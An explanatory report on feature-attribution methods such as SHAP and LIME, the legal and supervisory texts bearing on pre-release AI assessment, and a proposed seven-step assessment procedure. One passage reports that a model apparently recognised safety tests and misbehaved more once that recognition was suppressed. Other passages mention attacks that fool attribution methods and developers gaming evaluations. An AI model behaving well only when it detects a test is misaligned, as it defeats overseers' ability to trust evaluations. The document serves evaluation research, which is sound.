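The clearest successes involved faults that people could recognise immediately. Most readers know that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism and that snow is not part of a wolf. Each of these faults appeared in the explanation as a single item with a high score. A blurred background is harder to notice in a map of pixels, and a category split among three names spreads its effect over several small scores. In fraud detection, even a correct explanation may not look suspicious, because a high score for payment size could reflect either a sensible rule or a quirk of the training data.

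Participants in the favourable experiments also had a hint that something was wrong. People asked to choose the better of two classifiers could infer that one was worse, and students asked how a program tells wolves from huskies were prompted to look for possible cues. An assessor with one finished model gets no such hint. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, a general warning did not change the median rating of the faulty model among people who saw SmoothGrad maps. It lowered the median rating among those who used TCAV, probably because they could test the suspected feature directly.

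Some of the success credited to attributions comes from simply seeing the model's predictions. Twelve of the 27 students suspected that the model was relying on snow after seeing ten predictions, two of them wrong, and before reading any explanation. In the quality-testing study, the predicted labels alone were enough to expose three of the four faults. Attributions help more when a model gives the right answers for the wrong reasons, because it then makes few errors that could reveal the fault. The newsgroup classifier, for example, made few mistakes on held-out posts.

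None of these experiments compared people given attributions with people given the same amount of time to study the model's errors and subgroup results. It is still unclear, then, whether an assessor with a few hours would find more faults by reading attributions or by studying the model's errors.

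## What laws, standards and developers ask for before release

A lender that buys a credit model may face three demands for evidence about it. The developer has to document the model for customers and regulators before release, the lender does its own validation to check that the model is sound, and applicants get an explanation after a decision. SHAP scores could appear in all three, but regulators, model reviewers and rejected applicants want to know different things, and only some of them can check a score against the model.

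The laws and supervisory texts discussed here do not name or require SHAP, LIME or feature attribution in general. They permit it, some more broadly than others.

### Documentation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main documentation duties on the providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and AI in certain regulated products such as medical devices. *Recital 72* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) calls for transparency before such a system goes on the market.

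The current text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires providers to design the system so that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also write instructions covering accuracy, known risks and human oversight. "Where applicable", these must describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

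Article 13 does not specify the form of that information, so a provider could comply with a readable scoring table and no post-hoc method. AAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as one practice that can help providers comply. A provider that builds a SHAP chart into its product would have to describe the chart in the instructions. The instructions should presumably state the baseline, since a deployer cannot interpret a score of −12 without knowing what it is measured against.

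The provider also has to compile a technical file for regulators. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists its contents, which include:

- the system's general logic and what it is designed to optimise
- "the relevance of the different parameters"
- accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system will be used
- an assessment of the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs
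- test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible

The phrase about parameters comes closest to a request for feature importance, but it is ambiguous. Engineers usually use "parameters" to mean a network's learned weights, which number in the billions for a large network, while lawyers often mean the factors that determine an outcome. In the lawyers' sense, a global SHAP ranking would be a natural answer, but so would the coefficients of a readable model.

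Annex IV also doesn't specify how to measure relevance. In the earlier X-ray example, the watermark ranked below the patient's age by mean absolute SHAP score but above it by mean squared score. A provider could report whichever summary made a questionable feature look less important.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

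A system already on the market before its compliance date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The Act therefore does not require a company that sells a credit model to banks today to compile an Annex IV file for it, but the company will probably need one if it redesigns the model in 2028.

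Separate rules for general-purpose language models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. If a company builds such a model into a tool for screening job applications, the high-risk duties will cover the tool.

### Validation inside banks

US banks followed supervisory guidance known as SR 11-7 from 2011 until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it. Two other banking regulators adopted the same text.

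Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks generally validate a model before first using it. If a bank has an urgent business need for a model before validation, it should limit the model's use or monitor it more closely. Validators examine whether the design makes sense and compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The regulators accept that theory helps little in judging the design of some models, and suggest that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical.

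SHAP and LIME would fit most definitions of an interpretability measure, so this is the clearest opening for them in any of the official texts, though using them is only an option. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. Regulators can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

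The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. A SHAP chart that the developers made and interpreted themselves would not qualify.

Many banks buy their models, and the seller may keep the code and training data secret. The bank should still validate the model. It can query the model with LIME or Kernel SHAP, but Slack and colleagues devised an attack that can fool both methods, which is a reason not to rely on their scores alone.

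The US guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks have to work out their own controls for them. According to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA, the regulators plan to ask for information on both.

Canada's banking and insurance regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects more in its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, a narrower guideline from 2017 remains in place for deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *New E-23 Model Risk Management Guidelines*). The new guideline also covers insurers, and its definition of a model is broad enough to include language models.

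Explainability comes up at several stages of the Canadian guideline:

| Stage | What OSFI expects |
|---|---|
| Planning | The model's owner considers how much explainability the use requires, and whether a black box needs other controls. |
| Development | The institution sets explainability requirements, which may depend on the model's purpose, its autonomy, regulation and the effect on customers. |
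| Review | Reviewers independent of the developers may assess whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use. |
| Deployment | The institution reviews the requirements again and passes explanations to the people who need them. |

OSFI added much of this after institutions asked for more guidance on explainability, according to the letter accompanying its *Guideline E-23*. The guideline still lets each institution decide how explainable a model must be and which method to use. An institution can also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them. A bank could therefore probably deploy a black-box model without attribution scores if it could justify its other controls.

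A change of algorithm, parameters or data should prompt a new review. Retraining can reverse the SHAP ranking of correlated features, so a bank that retrains its credit model every quarter cannot rely on the ranking in last year's validation report.

### Explanations owed to a person

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in this position a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what that phrase meant in practice.

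*Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. The company responsible for the assessment must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Giving the person an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it.

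A lender might refuse an applicant and send SHAP scores of −12 for income, −5 for existing debt and 0 for age. The model may still use age despite the zero, and if the lender lists only the top few features, the applicant does not learn which other data the model used.

The scores also don't show what income would have been enough. The lender can find out by rerunning the model with higher incomes, which is close to what the court suggested.

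Because the company must describe what it "actually applied", its explanations must in effect be faithful to the model. If it sent people explanations from an unfaithful surrogate, like the one in Rudin's example, it would be describing a procedure it had not applied, however clear the wording.

Companies often object that explanations would reveal trade secrets. The court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot exclude the right as a general rule when a trade secret is involved.

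Borrowers have a more specific right under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on credit agreements for consumers* (2023), whose rules EU countries have had to apply since 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Article 18(8) covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data (text reproduced by Lawplayer). This appears to include cases where a loan officer makes the final decision.

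The consumer can ask for human intervention, including "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment and of its logic and risks. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. Automatically attaching a SHAP chart to every rejection would not be enough, because a member of staff has to be able to discuss the result.

The AI Act adds a further right, described on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. People significantly affected by a decision that a deployer based on the output of most types of Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so a borrower would usually rely on the GDPR or the credit directive. Article 86 may matter more to a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after reading an AI system's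 recommendation.

It is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 at present. It lies outside the chapter that the Digital Omnibus postponed, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. But the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until someone redesigns them.

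A deployer that must give an explanation under Article 86, such as a recruiter, may have bought the system from someone else and will then depend on what the provider supplied under Article 13. An assessor reviewing a system before purchase can check whether that information is enough by trying to write explanations for a few past decisions.

| Text | Demand | When it applies | Status of feature attribution |
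|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 and Annex IV | documentation | from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | permitted |
| US model risk guidance | validation | since 17 April 2026, not enforceable | permitted; "interpretability measures" are one option |
| OSFI Guideline E-23 | validation | from 1 May 2027 | permitted; explainability expected, method left open |
| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | explanation | now | permitted if the person can understand it |
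| Consumer credit directive, Article 18(8) | explanation | since 20 November 2026, through national law | permitted if clear and comprehensible |
| AI Act, Article 86 | explanation | formally since 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect before December 2027 | permitted if clear and meaningful |

### Voluntary standards and tests

Organisations that want more detail can turn to voluntary standards such as TS 6254, which ISO/IEC (2025) published in September 2025. It describes methods for explaining machine-learning models and gives guidance on when they apply, starting from what different groups, including industry, researchers and policy makers, want an explanation to achieve.

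TS 6254 is a technical specification, a type of document that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish when a subject is still developing or when there is not enough agreement for a full International Standard. A developer can use it to choose a method and justify the choice, but following it does not show that the resulting explanations are faithful. A provider could still list it in an Annex IV file, because providers that have not applied the EU's official harmonised standards must list the other standards and technical specifications they used.

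The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. Its explanations should be understandable to the people who receive them and should correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough.

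The principle of correct explanations corresponds to faithfulness. NIST treats it as separate from the accuracy of the decision, because an explanation can correctly describe how a model reached a wrong answer. Attribution scores don't address the principle about operating conditions. SHAP divides up a prediction for an applicant unlike anyone in the training data the same way it does for a typical applicant, and the chart contains no warning that the applicant is unusual.

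AI Verify, a testing framework that Singapore's government launched in 2022, goes further than any of these texts because its software computes SHAP scores. It combines technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with questions about how the organisation developed and manages the system. The original technical tests are for models that classify or predict from tables and images, so they do not suit language models that write free text.

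AI Verify does not set a pass mark, so a company can report that it ran the SHAP test without showing that the model relies on acceptable features. Someone still has to read the scores and decide whether, for example, a high rank for postcode is a problem.

### Evidence in system cards

AI laboratories publish much of their pre-release evidence in system cards, reports that accompany new models. Their interpretability evidence can look very different from a SHAP chart. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for internal features that became more active on safety tests over the course of training. Some of these features were associated with fake or suspicious situations, which suggested that the model could tell it was being tested.

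The researchers then suppressed such features and reran the tests. In some cases the model misbehaved more often. Its good behaviour on the original tests may therefore have depended partly on recognising them as tests, which matters to anyone relying on the results to predict how it will behave in use.

Applying SHAP or LIME to the prompt could help identify which words made the scenario look artificial. An assessor could then rewrite those words and repeat the test. This would need access only to the model's outputs, but the rewritten scenario might contain other clues. Suppressing internal features avoids the need to find every clue, but it requires the model's weights and may disturb other parts of the computation.

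### The same scores for applicants and reviewers

An answer can comply on paper with a legal right to an explanation and still tell people little. "Income −12, existing debt −5" arguably lists the main elements of a decision. But when Kaur and colleagues surveyed people with machine-learning experience, few could describe what such scores represented, and most rejected applicants would presumably do worse.

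*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Attribution scores rarely do this on their own, because a decision can be correct even when its LIME score contradicts common sense, as Freiesleben and colleagues proved. A list of the data the lender held and the results of rerunning the model with different values would help a loan applicant more.

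The case for attribution scores is stronger when validating a model than when explaining a decision to an applicant. A reviewer has the model and can repeat the calculation, change the baseline or test a suspicious feature directly, so a misleading score wastes only the time it takes to run another test. An applicant who receives one chart cannot check it and, if it is misleading, may spend months trying to improve the wrong thing.

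But a bank could also comply only superficially, by attaching a SHAP chart to its validation report, noting that the top features look sensible and recording that it has assessed explainability. Neither the US nor the Canadian text specifically rules this out, although both expect critical review. The person approving the model would learn more from a report that named a suspicious feature, described how the reviewer tested it and gave the result.

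## A standard procedure for a pre-release assessment

No standards body has published a complete procedure for using attribution scores in a pre-release assessment. Researchers have proposed parts of one, mostly checklists for reporting explanations and criteria for judging them. The seven steps below combine those proposals with some additions, and a table gives the origin of each step.

### Proposals for standardising explanations

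Researchers were calling for standards within a few years of SHAP's release. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposed a framework for assessing explanation methods systematically. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) said there was still no standard way to measure how explainable a model is.

There are now too many measures to compare easily. Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, reviewed eleven surveys of the field, one of which sorted the measures in 362 publications into 41 groups. Papers often use one name for different measures, or several names for the same one. Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that each new measure come with a card stating which property the measure targets, what it assumes, when it fails, and how a method could get a good result without giving better explanations. Their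 example card, for the deletion test, treats a high value as good, although a low value is better for the area under a deletion curve, so an assessor's record should also state which direction is better.

*Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) draws 20 criteria from 65 studies and explains when each applies. It identifies three ways to check whether an explanation picks out the features a model uses. The first is to test the explanation method on a model simple enough to read, but this gives an assessor little information about the black-box model under review. The second is to compare the method's scores with those of a more exact method, but an assessor who can run the more exact method doesn't need the other one. The third is to change the input and observe the output,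 which is practical but often gives different results under different settings. An assessor who chooses the settings after seeing the results could therefore pick the ones that support a preferred conclusion.

### The ten-item checklist

Sarpong and Commey published the most detailed list of settings to report in July 2026. It has ten items:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, its training data, the inputs and the number being explained |
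| R2 | What counts as a feature, and any change to the scores before display, such as smoothing or dropping signs |
| R3 | The baseline, or the source and number of background examples |
| R4 | The value function, or how the method generates altered copies |
| R5 | The path and number of steps, or how the method samples subsets of features |
| R6 | Which mathematical properties, such as completeness, the method has and lacks |
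| R7 | The approximation error, number of samples, random seeds and variation between runs |
| R8 | The result of at least one test that scrambles the model's weights or its training labels |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known failures that could affect this case |

The record can be short. Sarpong and Commey fill in the list for a credit model in one paragraph, which mentions 14 columns, 1,000 background rows, and a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio.

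Sarpong and Commey's example also shows why a complete record may not be enough. It gives an infidelity of 0.012 with nothing to compare it to. If the random changes in that test typically moved the predicted probability by 0.11, an explanation that scored every column zero would do equally well, because 0.11² is about 0.012. Their checklist is a proposal to authors and reviewers, and it sets no pass marks.

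### Results that cannot offset each other

If the assessor averages a method's scores, good results on some measures can hide a bad result on another. For example, a method that scored 1.0 for stability, 0.95 for agreement with other methods, 0.95 for speed and 0.3 for finding faults would have a fairly high average of 0.8, even though it misses most faults.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, avoid this by keeping six results separate. Their audit covers models that detect attacks on computer networks. It records:

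- whether replacing the top features changes the output
- whether repeated runs give the same top features
- whether the scores survive a deliberate attack on the input, after software has repaired the input to obey network rules
- whether different methods and models agree
- whether a model trained on only the top features still performs well
- how long each explanation takes

El-Mahmoud and colleagues call this profile "intentionally noncompensatory", meaning a strong result in one row cannot make up for a weak one in another.

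In their tests, repeated runs of LIME gave exactly the same top features in six of 12 combinations of model and dataset. But LIME's altered copies could describe impossible traffic, such as a connection that does not use the TCP protocol but carries TCP flags. When the researchers changed the sampling and ruled out impossible traffic, the average overlap between runs in those six cases fell from 1 to 0.575. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The measure of faithfulness also changed sign in five of the 12 combinations.

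El-Mahmoud and colleagues set no minimum for any of the six results in the audit, and they have not published the seeds and data splits needed to repeat it exactly. For a release procedure, the assessor has to set minimums before the test.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework for medical devices by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, suggests testing the criteria in a fixed order. An explanation must first be consistent, then plausible, then faithful, and only then do doctors test whether it is useful. This order saves the doctors' time, but it could hide faults. In one of the paper's examples, a heatmap correctly shows that a flawed classifier relies on patient information in the background of a scan, but the heatmap would do badly on plausibility. The procedure below therefore has no plausibility test.

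### The seven steps

| Step | What the assessor does | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | States the question and what would count as a fault | Published advice to start from the decision; the numerical definition of a fault is an addition |
| 2 | Fixes the target, features, baseline, method, seed and query budget in advance | Items R1 to R5 and R7 of the checklist, combined with preregistration |
| 3 | Calibrates on planted faults and clean models | Published experiments with planted faults; blind reading and minimum detection rates are additions |
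| 4 | Runs the method on a stated sample | An addition, apart from stating the inputs (R1) |
| 5 | Checks stability and tries a second method | R7, R9 and the six-part audit |
| 6 | Confirms every suspected dependence by changing the input and querying the model | Direct querying, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend; making it compulsory is an addition |
| 7 | Records the result and the conclusions it cannot support | R10 and the cards for measures; the list of unsupported conclusions is an addition |

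Nobody has yet tested the combination.

### Stating the question for a complaint sorter

Suppose a bank wants a language model to sort customer complaints into "urgent" and "standard". According to the UK AI Security Institute, France's national institute for AI evaluation advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision the evaluation will inform. For the bank, that decision is whether to let the model sort complaints without a person checking each one.

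The bank wants to know whether the model relies on anything other than what happened and how badly it affects the customer. The complaints team lists what it considers relevant, including any mention of legal action, and forbids the model from using the customer's name or branch. The model has a fault if changing only an irrelevant detail would move more than 5% of complaints to the other queue.

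The assessor then fixes the settings:

- Target: the log-odds of "urgent" against "standard".
- Features: eight parts, made up of the three fields on the complaint form (name, branch and channel) and five passages of the letter.
- Baseline: form fields take their values from four other complaints, because the form never leaves them blank. The method deletes missing passages.
- Method: exact Shapley values, which need 256 subsets × 4 complaints = 1,024 queries per letter.
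- Seed: the number that selects the four other complaints.
- Reading rule: the assessor may list up to five suspected cues per model.

The assessor gives a dated copy of this plan to someone outside the team. Psychologists call this preregistration, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends it for machine learning because a long enough search through possible analyses is almost certain to produce a false positive. In a safety assessment, a false negative is at least as worrying, since a developer could keep changing the baseline until a suspicious feature dropped out of the top five. The assessor can still follow up surprises, but should label that work as exploratory and confirm any findings on new complaints.

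### Calibrating on planted faults

Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text models in which researchers add a known cue to the training data, verify that the trained model uses it, and check whether the attribution method ranks it near the top. The bank can do this with 20 copies of its model. In each copy's training data, a different cue, such as a branch name, a polite phrase or poor spelling, coincides with the label "urgent". In the training data for another 20 copies, the same cues appear equally often but at random, regardless of the label. A colleague shuffles the 40 copies, and the assessor reads the scores without knowing which copies were trained with a cue linked to the label.

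Suppose the assessor finds 18 of the 20 planted faults. The detection rate is 90%, but 20 trials leave a lot of uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express it:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If the assessor finds a proportion of 0.9, with *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96, Wilson's 95% interval runs from about 70% to 97%. The textbook interval, 0.9 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. If the assessor had found all 20, the textbook interval would have zero width, while Wilson's would start at 84%.

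Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated language-model evaluations. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or a simple Bayesian interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson for yes-or-no results. Wilson intervals can be too narrow in extreme cases. With 11 trials and a true rate of 95%, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that they contained the true rate only 89% of the time. For 18 out of 20, the more cautious exact method gives 68% to 99%, so the choice of method hardly matters here.

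The types of fault matter more. The assessor may have found all 15 cues that were a single name or phrase, but only three of the five that were spread across the letter, such as poor spelling. The interval for the spread-out cues is 23% to 88%. The overall rate of 90% would then depend on the mix of faults the bank planted, and real faults may be harder to find than any of them.

Suppose the assessor raises false alarms on three of the 20 clean copies, or 15%. Before counting an alarm as false, the assessor should test the suspected cue directly, because a copy without a planted fault may still have learned a real fault.

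These two rates show how much a quiet result is worth. If the bank believed beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a fault, then finding nothing lowers it to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.85} \approx 1.3\%$$

If the true detection rate is only 70%, the answer is about 3.8%. Both figures hold only if a real fault is as easy to find as the planted ones.

If the assessor changes the settings after seeing these results, the detection rate no longer applies, and the new settings need a fresh set of planted faults. Testing with planted faults is expensive because explaining 50 complaints for each of the 40 copies takes about two million queries, ten times as many as explaining 200 complaints for the model under review. A bank with less money could plant fewer faults and accept a wider interval for the detection rate.

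### Running the test and confirming suspicions

The assessor runs the method on 200 past complaints. Of these, 60 are drawn at random and 140 come from groups where faults seem more likely, such as very short complaints and those written in a second language. The 140 make faults easier to find, but the assessor can estimate how common a fault is only from the random 60.

To check stability, the assessor repeats the explanations with a new seed and with trivial edits, such as an extra blank line. If the weights are available, the assessor also applies a method with different assumptions, such as layer-wise relevance propagation. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey advise first checking that both explain the same number and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and value functions, and then measuring each method's sampling error. A disagreement is worth reporting as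 real only if it remains after these checks.

Agreement between attribution methods also needs careful interpretation, because it can reflect a shared setup. In the network audit, versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed almost perfectly on some datasets, but both were applied to the same neural network and used baselines selected by the same rule.

The assessor then tests each suspected cue by changing it in real complaints and querying the model. The forbidden cues get this test whatever their scores:

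| Cue | Attribution scores | Effect of changing it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Highest-scoring part in 31 of 200 letters | New queue for 14 of 60 random letters | Fault |
| Closing lines | High in many letters | No new queue in 60 random letters | Probably a false alarm |
| Mention of a solicitor | High wherever it occurs | New queue for 22 of 40 letters | Real dependence, which the complaints team allows |
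| Customer's name | Near zero | No new queue in 60 random letters | No reliance found |

The 95% interval for the branch is 14% to 35%, well above the 5% limit. Replacing the closing lines with a different polite ending had no effect, so they probably scored highly because deleting them made letters look cut off.

Finding no effect from changing the name in 60 random letters does not rule out that the model uses it. If the name affected 5% of complaints, a random sample of 60 would include none of them with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the model could still rely on the name in about 5% of complaints. A bank that would tolerate only 1% needs 299 random letters without an effect. These limits apply only to the replacement names the assessor tried. Replacing one English name with another would not reveal discrimination against people with Polish names.

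Reading the scores of the 60 letters without changing any names would give weaker evidence. If only 70% of the letters in which the name mattered had high scores, the limit would rise from 5% to about 7%.

### What goes in the record

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that a report should let readers judge the quality and limits of an evaluation, and let other evaluators repeat it where feasible. For the complaint sorter, the record would contain the plan, the ten checklist items, the calibration results for each type of fault, and every direct test, including the ones that found nothing. It would also list conclusions that the evidence does not support:

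- that the model never uses the customer's name
- that it has no faults besides the branch
- that it treats complaints in other languages the same way
- that a retrained version would behave the same

Gipiškis and Kurasova require a short justification for any field marked "not applicable", which suits a release record better than allowing gaps. If the space for planted faults were left empty, the reader couldn't tell whether the assessor had skipped the calibration or forgotten to report it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for AI evaluations in general, treats a partly completed card as useful, which makes sense for comparing published results.

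### Image classifiers and chat models

The seven steps stay the same for other models, but most of the settings change:

| Part of the record | Complaint sorter | Mammogram classifier | General chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Log-odds of "urgent" | Score for a lesion | Log-probability of a fixed answer, or a judged property of new answers |
| Features | Form fields and passages | Regions of the image | Parts of the prompt, earlier messages and documents |
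| Baseline | Values from other forms, deleted passages | Healthy tissue or a blurred copy | Neutral wording |
| Planted faults | A branch, a phrase, poor spelling | A hospital tag, overall brightness | A habit added by fine-tuning or by a hidden instruction |
| Sample | Past complaints | Scans from each hospital and type of machine | Written scenarios |
| Direct test | Swap one part | Paint out the tag, or add it to other scans | Change one detail and compare several answers to each version |

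For images, the record should describe changes that occur in practice. Lago and colleagues varied the X-ray dose and rotated the images in a study of 150 synthetic mammograms, half with a lesion at a known position. The heatmaps changed noticeably, though the model's accuracy stayed stable. Synthetic scans are useful for planting faults because the assessor controls everything in them, but a detection rate measured on them may not carry over to real patients.

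The image record also needs to list changes in the heatmap separately from changes in the prediction. In one example, Lago and colleagues removed the region that a heatmap highlighted most. The heatmap changed a lot but the prediction did not, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. Under step 6, this result would not confirm that the model depends on the region, although another part of the image might have supplied the same information once the region was removed.

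A chat model is harder to assess because nobody can list its possible inputs or draw a random sample from them before release. Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models an open problem and name no preferred method. An assessor can still test a narrow question, such as whether the model's medical advice depends on the user's stated nationality. The sample then consists of written scenarios, and the 5% limit applies only to scenarios of that kind.

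Testing more families of scenarios requires more prompts in each one. With ten families and 60 random prompts in each, every limit holds with 95% confidence on its own, but the chance that at least one is wrong is higher. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 104 prompts per family. The model's answers to the same prompt also vary by chance, so each version of a prompt needs several answers. With ten answers to each of two versions, the ten families would require 20,800 answers.

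Calibration is easier for a chat model in one respect, because an assessor who cannot retrain the model may still be able to plant a fault with a hidden instruction, such as "give shorter answers to users who mention Leeds". But the instruction is part of the input, and the model may process it differently from a habit learned in training. The record should therefore give separate detection rates for faults planted by instruction and faults learned in training.

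### Who should run the assessment

The developer's own staff can do the most thorough assessment, because they have the training data and can make altered copies of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the forum's member AI companies use internal teams to assess the model and outside experts to confirm or supplement that work where appropriate. But internal teams are judging their own company's model. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a speech by Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, who criticised a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for a group of nine countries and the European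 Union, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption.

Dividing the work between the developer and an outsider would keep most of the advantages of both. The developer trains the altered copies to the outsider's specification. The outsider keeps the record of which copies are faulty, chooses the random sample and checks the direct tests. The people who read the scores can belong to either organisation, since they do not know which copies are faulty.

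What an outsider can do alone depends on access:

- With text outputs only, the outsider can run direct tests and count how often the queue changes.
- With probabilities as well, the outsider can compute Shapley values and detect smaller effects.
- With the weights, the outsider can add gradient-based methods, scramble the network and fine-tune copies with planted faults.
- With the training data, the outsider can also look for the source of a suspected cue, such as a branch that once marked every complaint as urgent.

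An assessor who has only text outputs should still complete step 6, because it is the step that most directly answers the bank's question.

### Testing again after an update

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a system that passed its tests last month may behave differently today. The record should therefore identify the exact version of the model, its instructions and any software that prepares the input.

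Repeating everything after each small change would be too expensive for most organisations, but the direct tests need few queries. Testing three cues on 60 letters takes 240 queries, 60 for the original letters and 180 for the altered ones. The bank could run these tests after every update and repeat the full attribution run whenever it retrains the model, since retraining can introduce cues that nobody has thought to test. It can probably reuse the calibration if the type of model and the form of the complaints stay the same. Planting a few new faults would show whether detection has become much worse.

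Each round needs a fresh random sample, because a model that the bank retrained on the 60 letters and their altered copies could learn to ignore the branch in those letters while still using it elsewhere.

### Whether developers would optimise for the test

Developers can game a fixed procedure. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, warn that people can adjust an evaluation's settings until they get the result they want, or tune explanations to score well on a measure without describing the model any better. They still want standard measures, and argue that manipulation is easier under the current lack of standards because everyone can choose their own test.

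Fixing the settings in advance prevents the first kind of manipulation. The outsider can guard against the second by keeping the planted cues and the sample secret until the assessment is over, while still publishing the procedure. The Canadian institute accepts similar exceptions to openness for sensitive test material, partly to keep it out of training data.

Direct tests are harder to game than attribution scores. A developer can make the scores for the branch look harmless while the model keeps using it, but the usual way to pass a test that swaps branches in unseen letters is to stop the model from relying on them, which is what the bank wanted. A developer could still remove only the cues that assessors usually test. The attribution run is meant to find the others, so its detection rate on unfamiliar planted faults matters more than its rate on familiar ones, and the outsider should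 invent new types of fault for each assessment.

Seth and Sankarapu also report the objection that no single standard could suit both medical imaging and financial auditing. They favour a common core with additional measures for each field. The seven steps are compatible with this approach because they set the order of work and the contents of the record, but let the bank and the hospital each decide what counts as a fault and how many missed faults they can accept.
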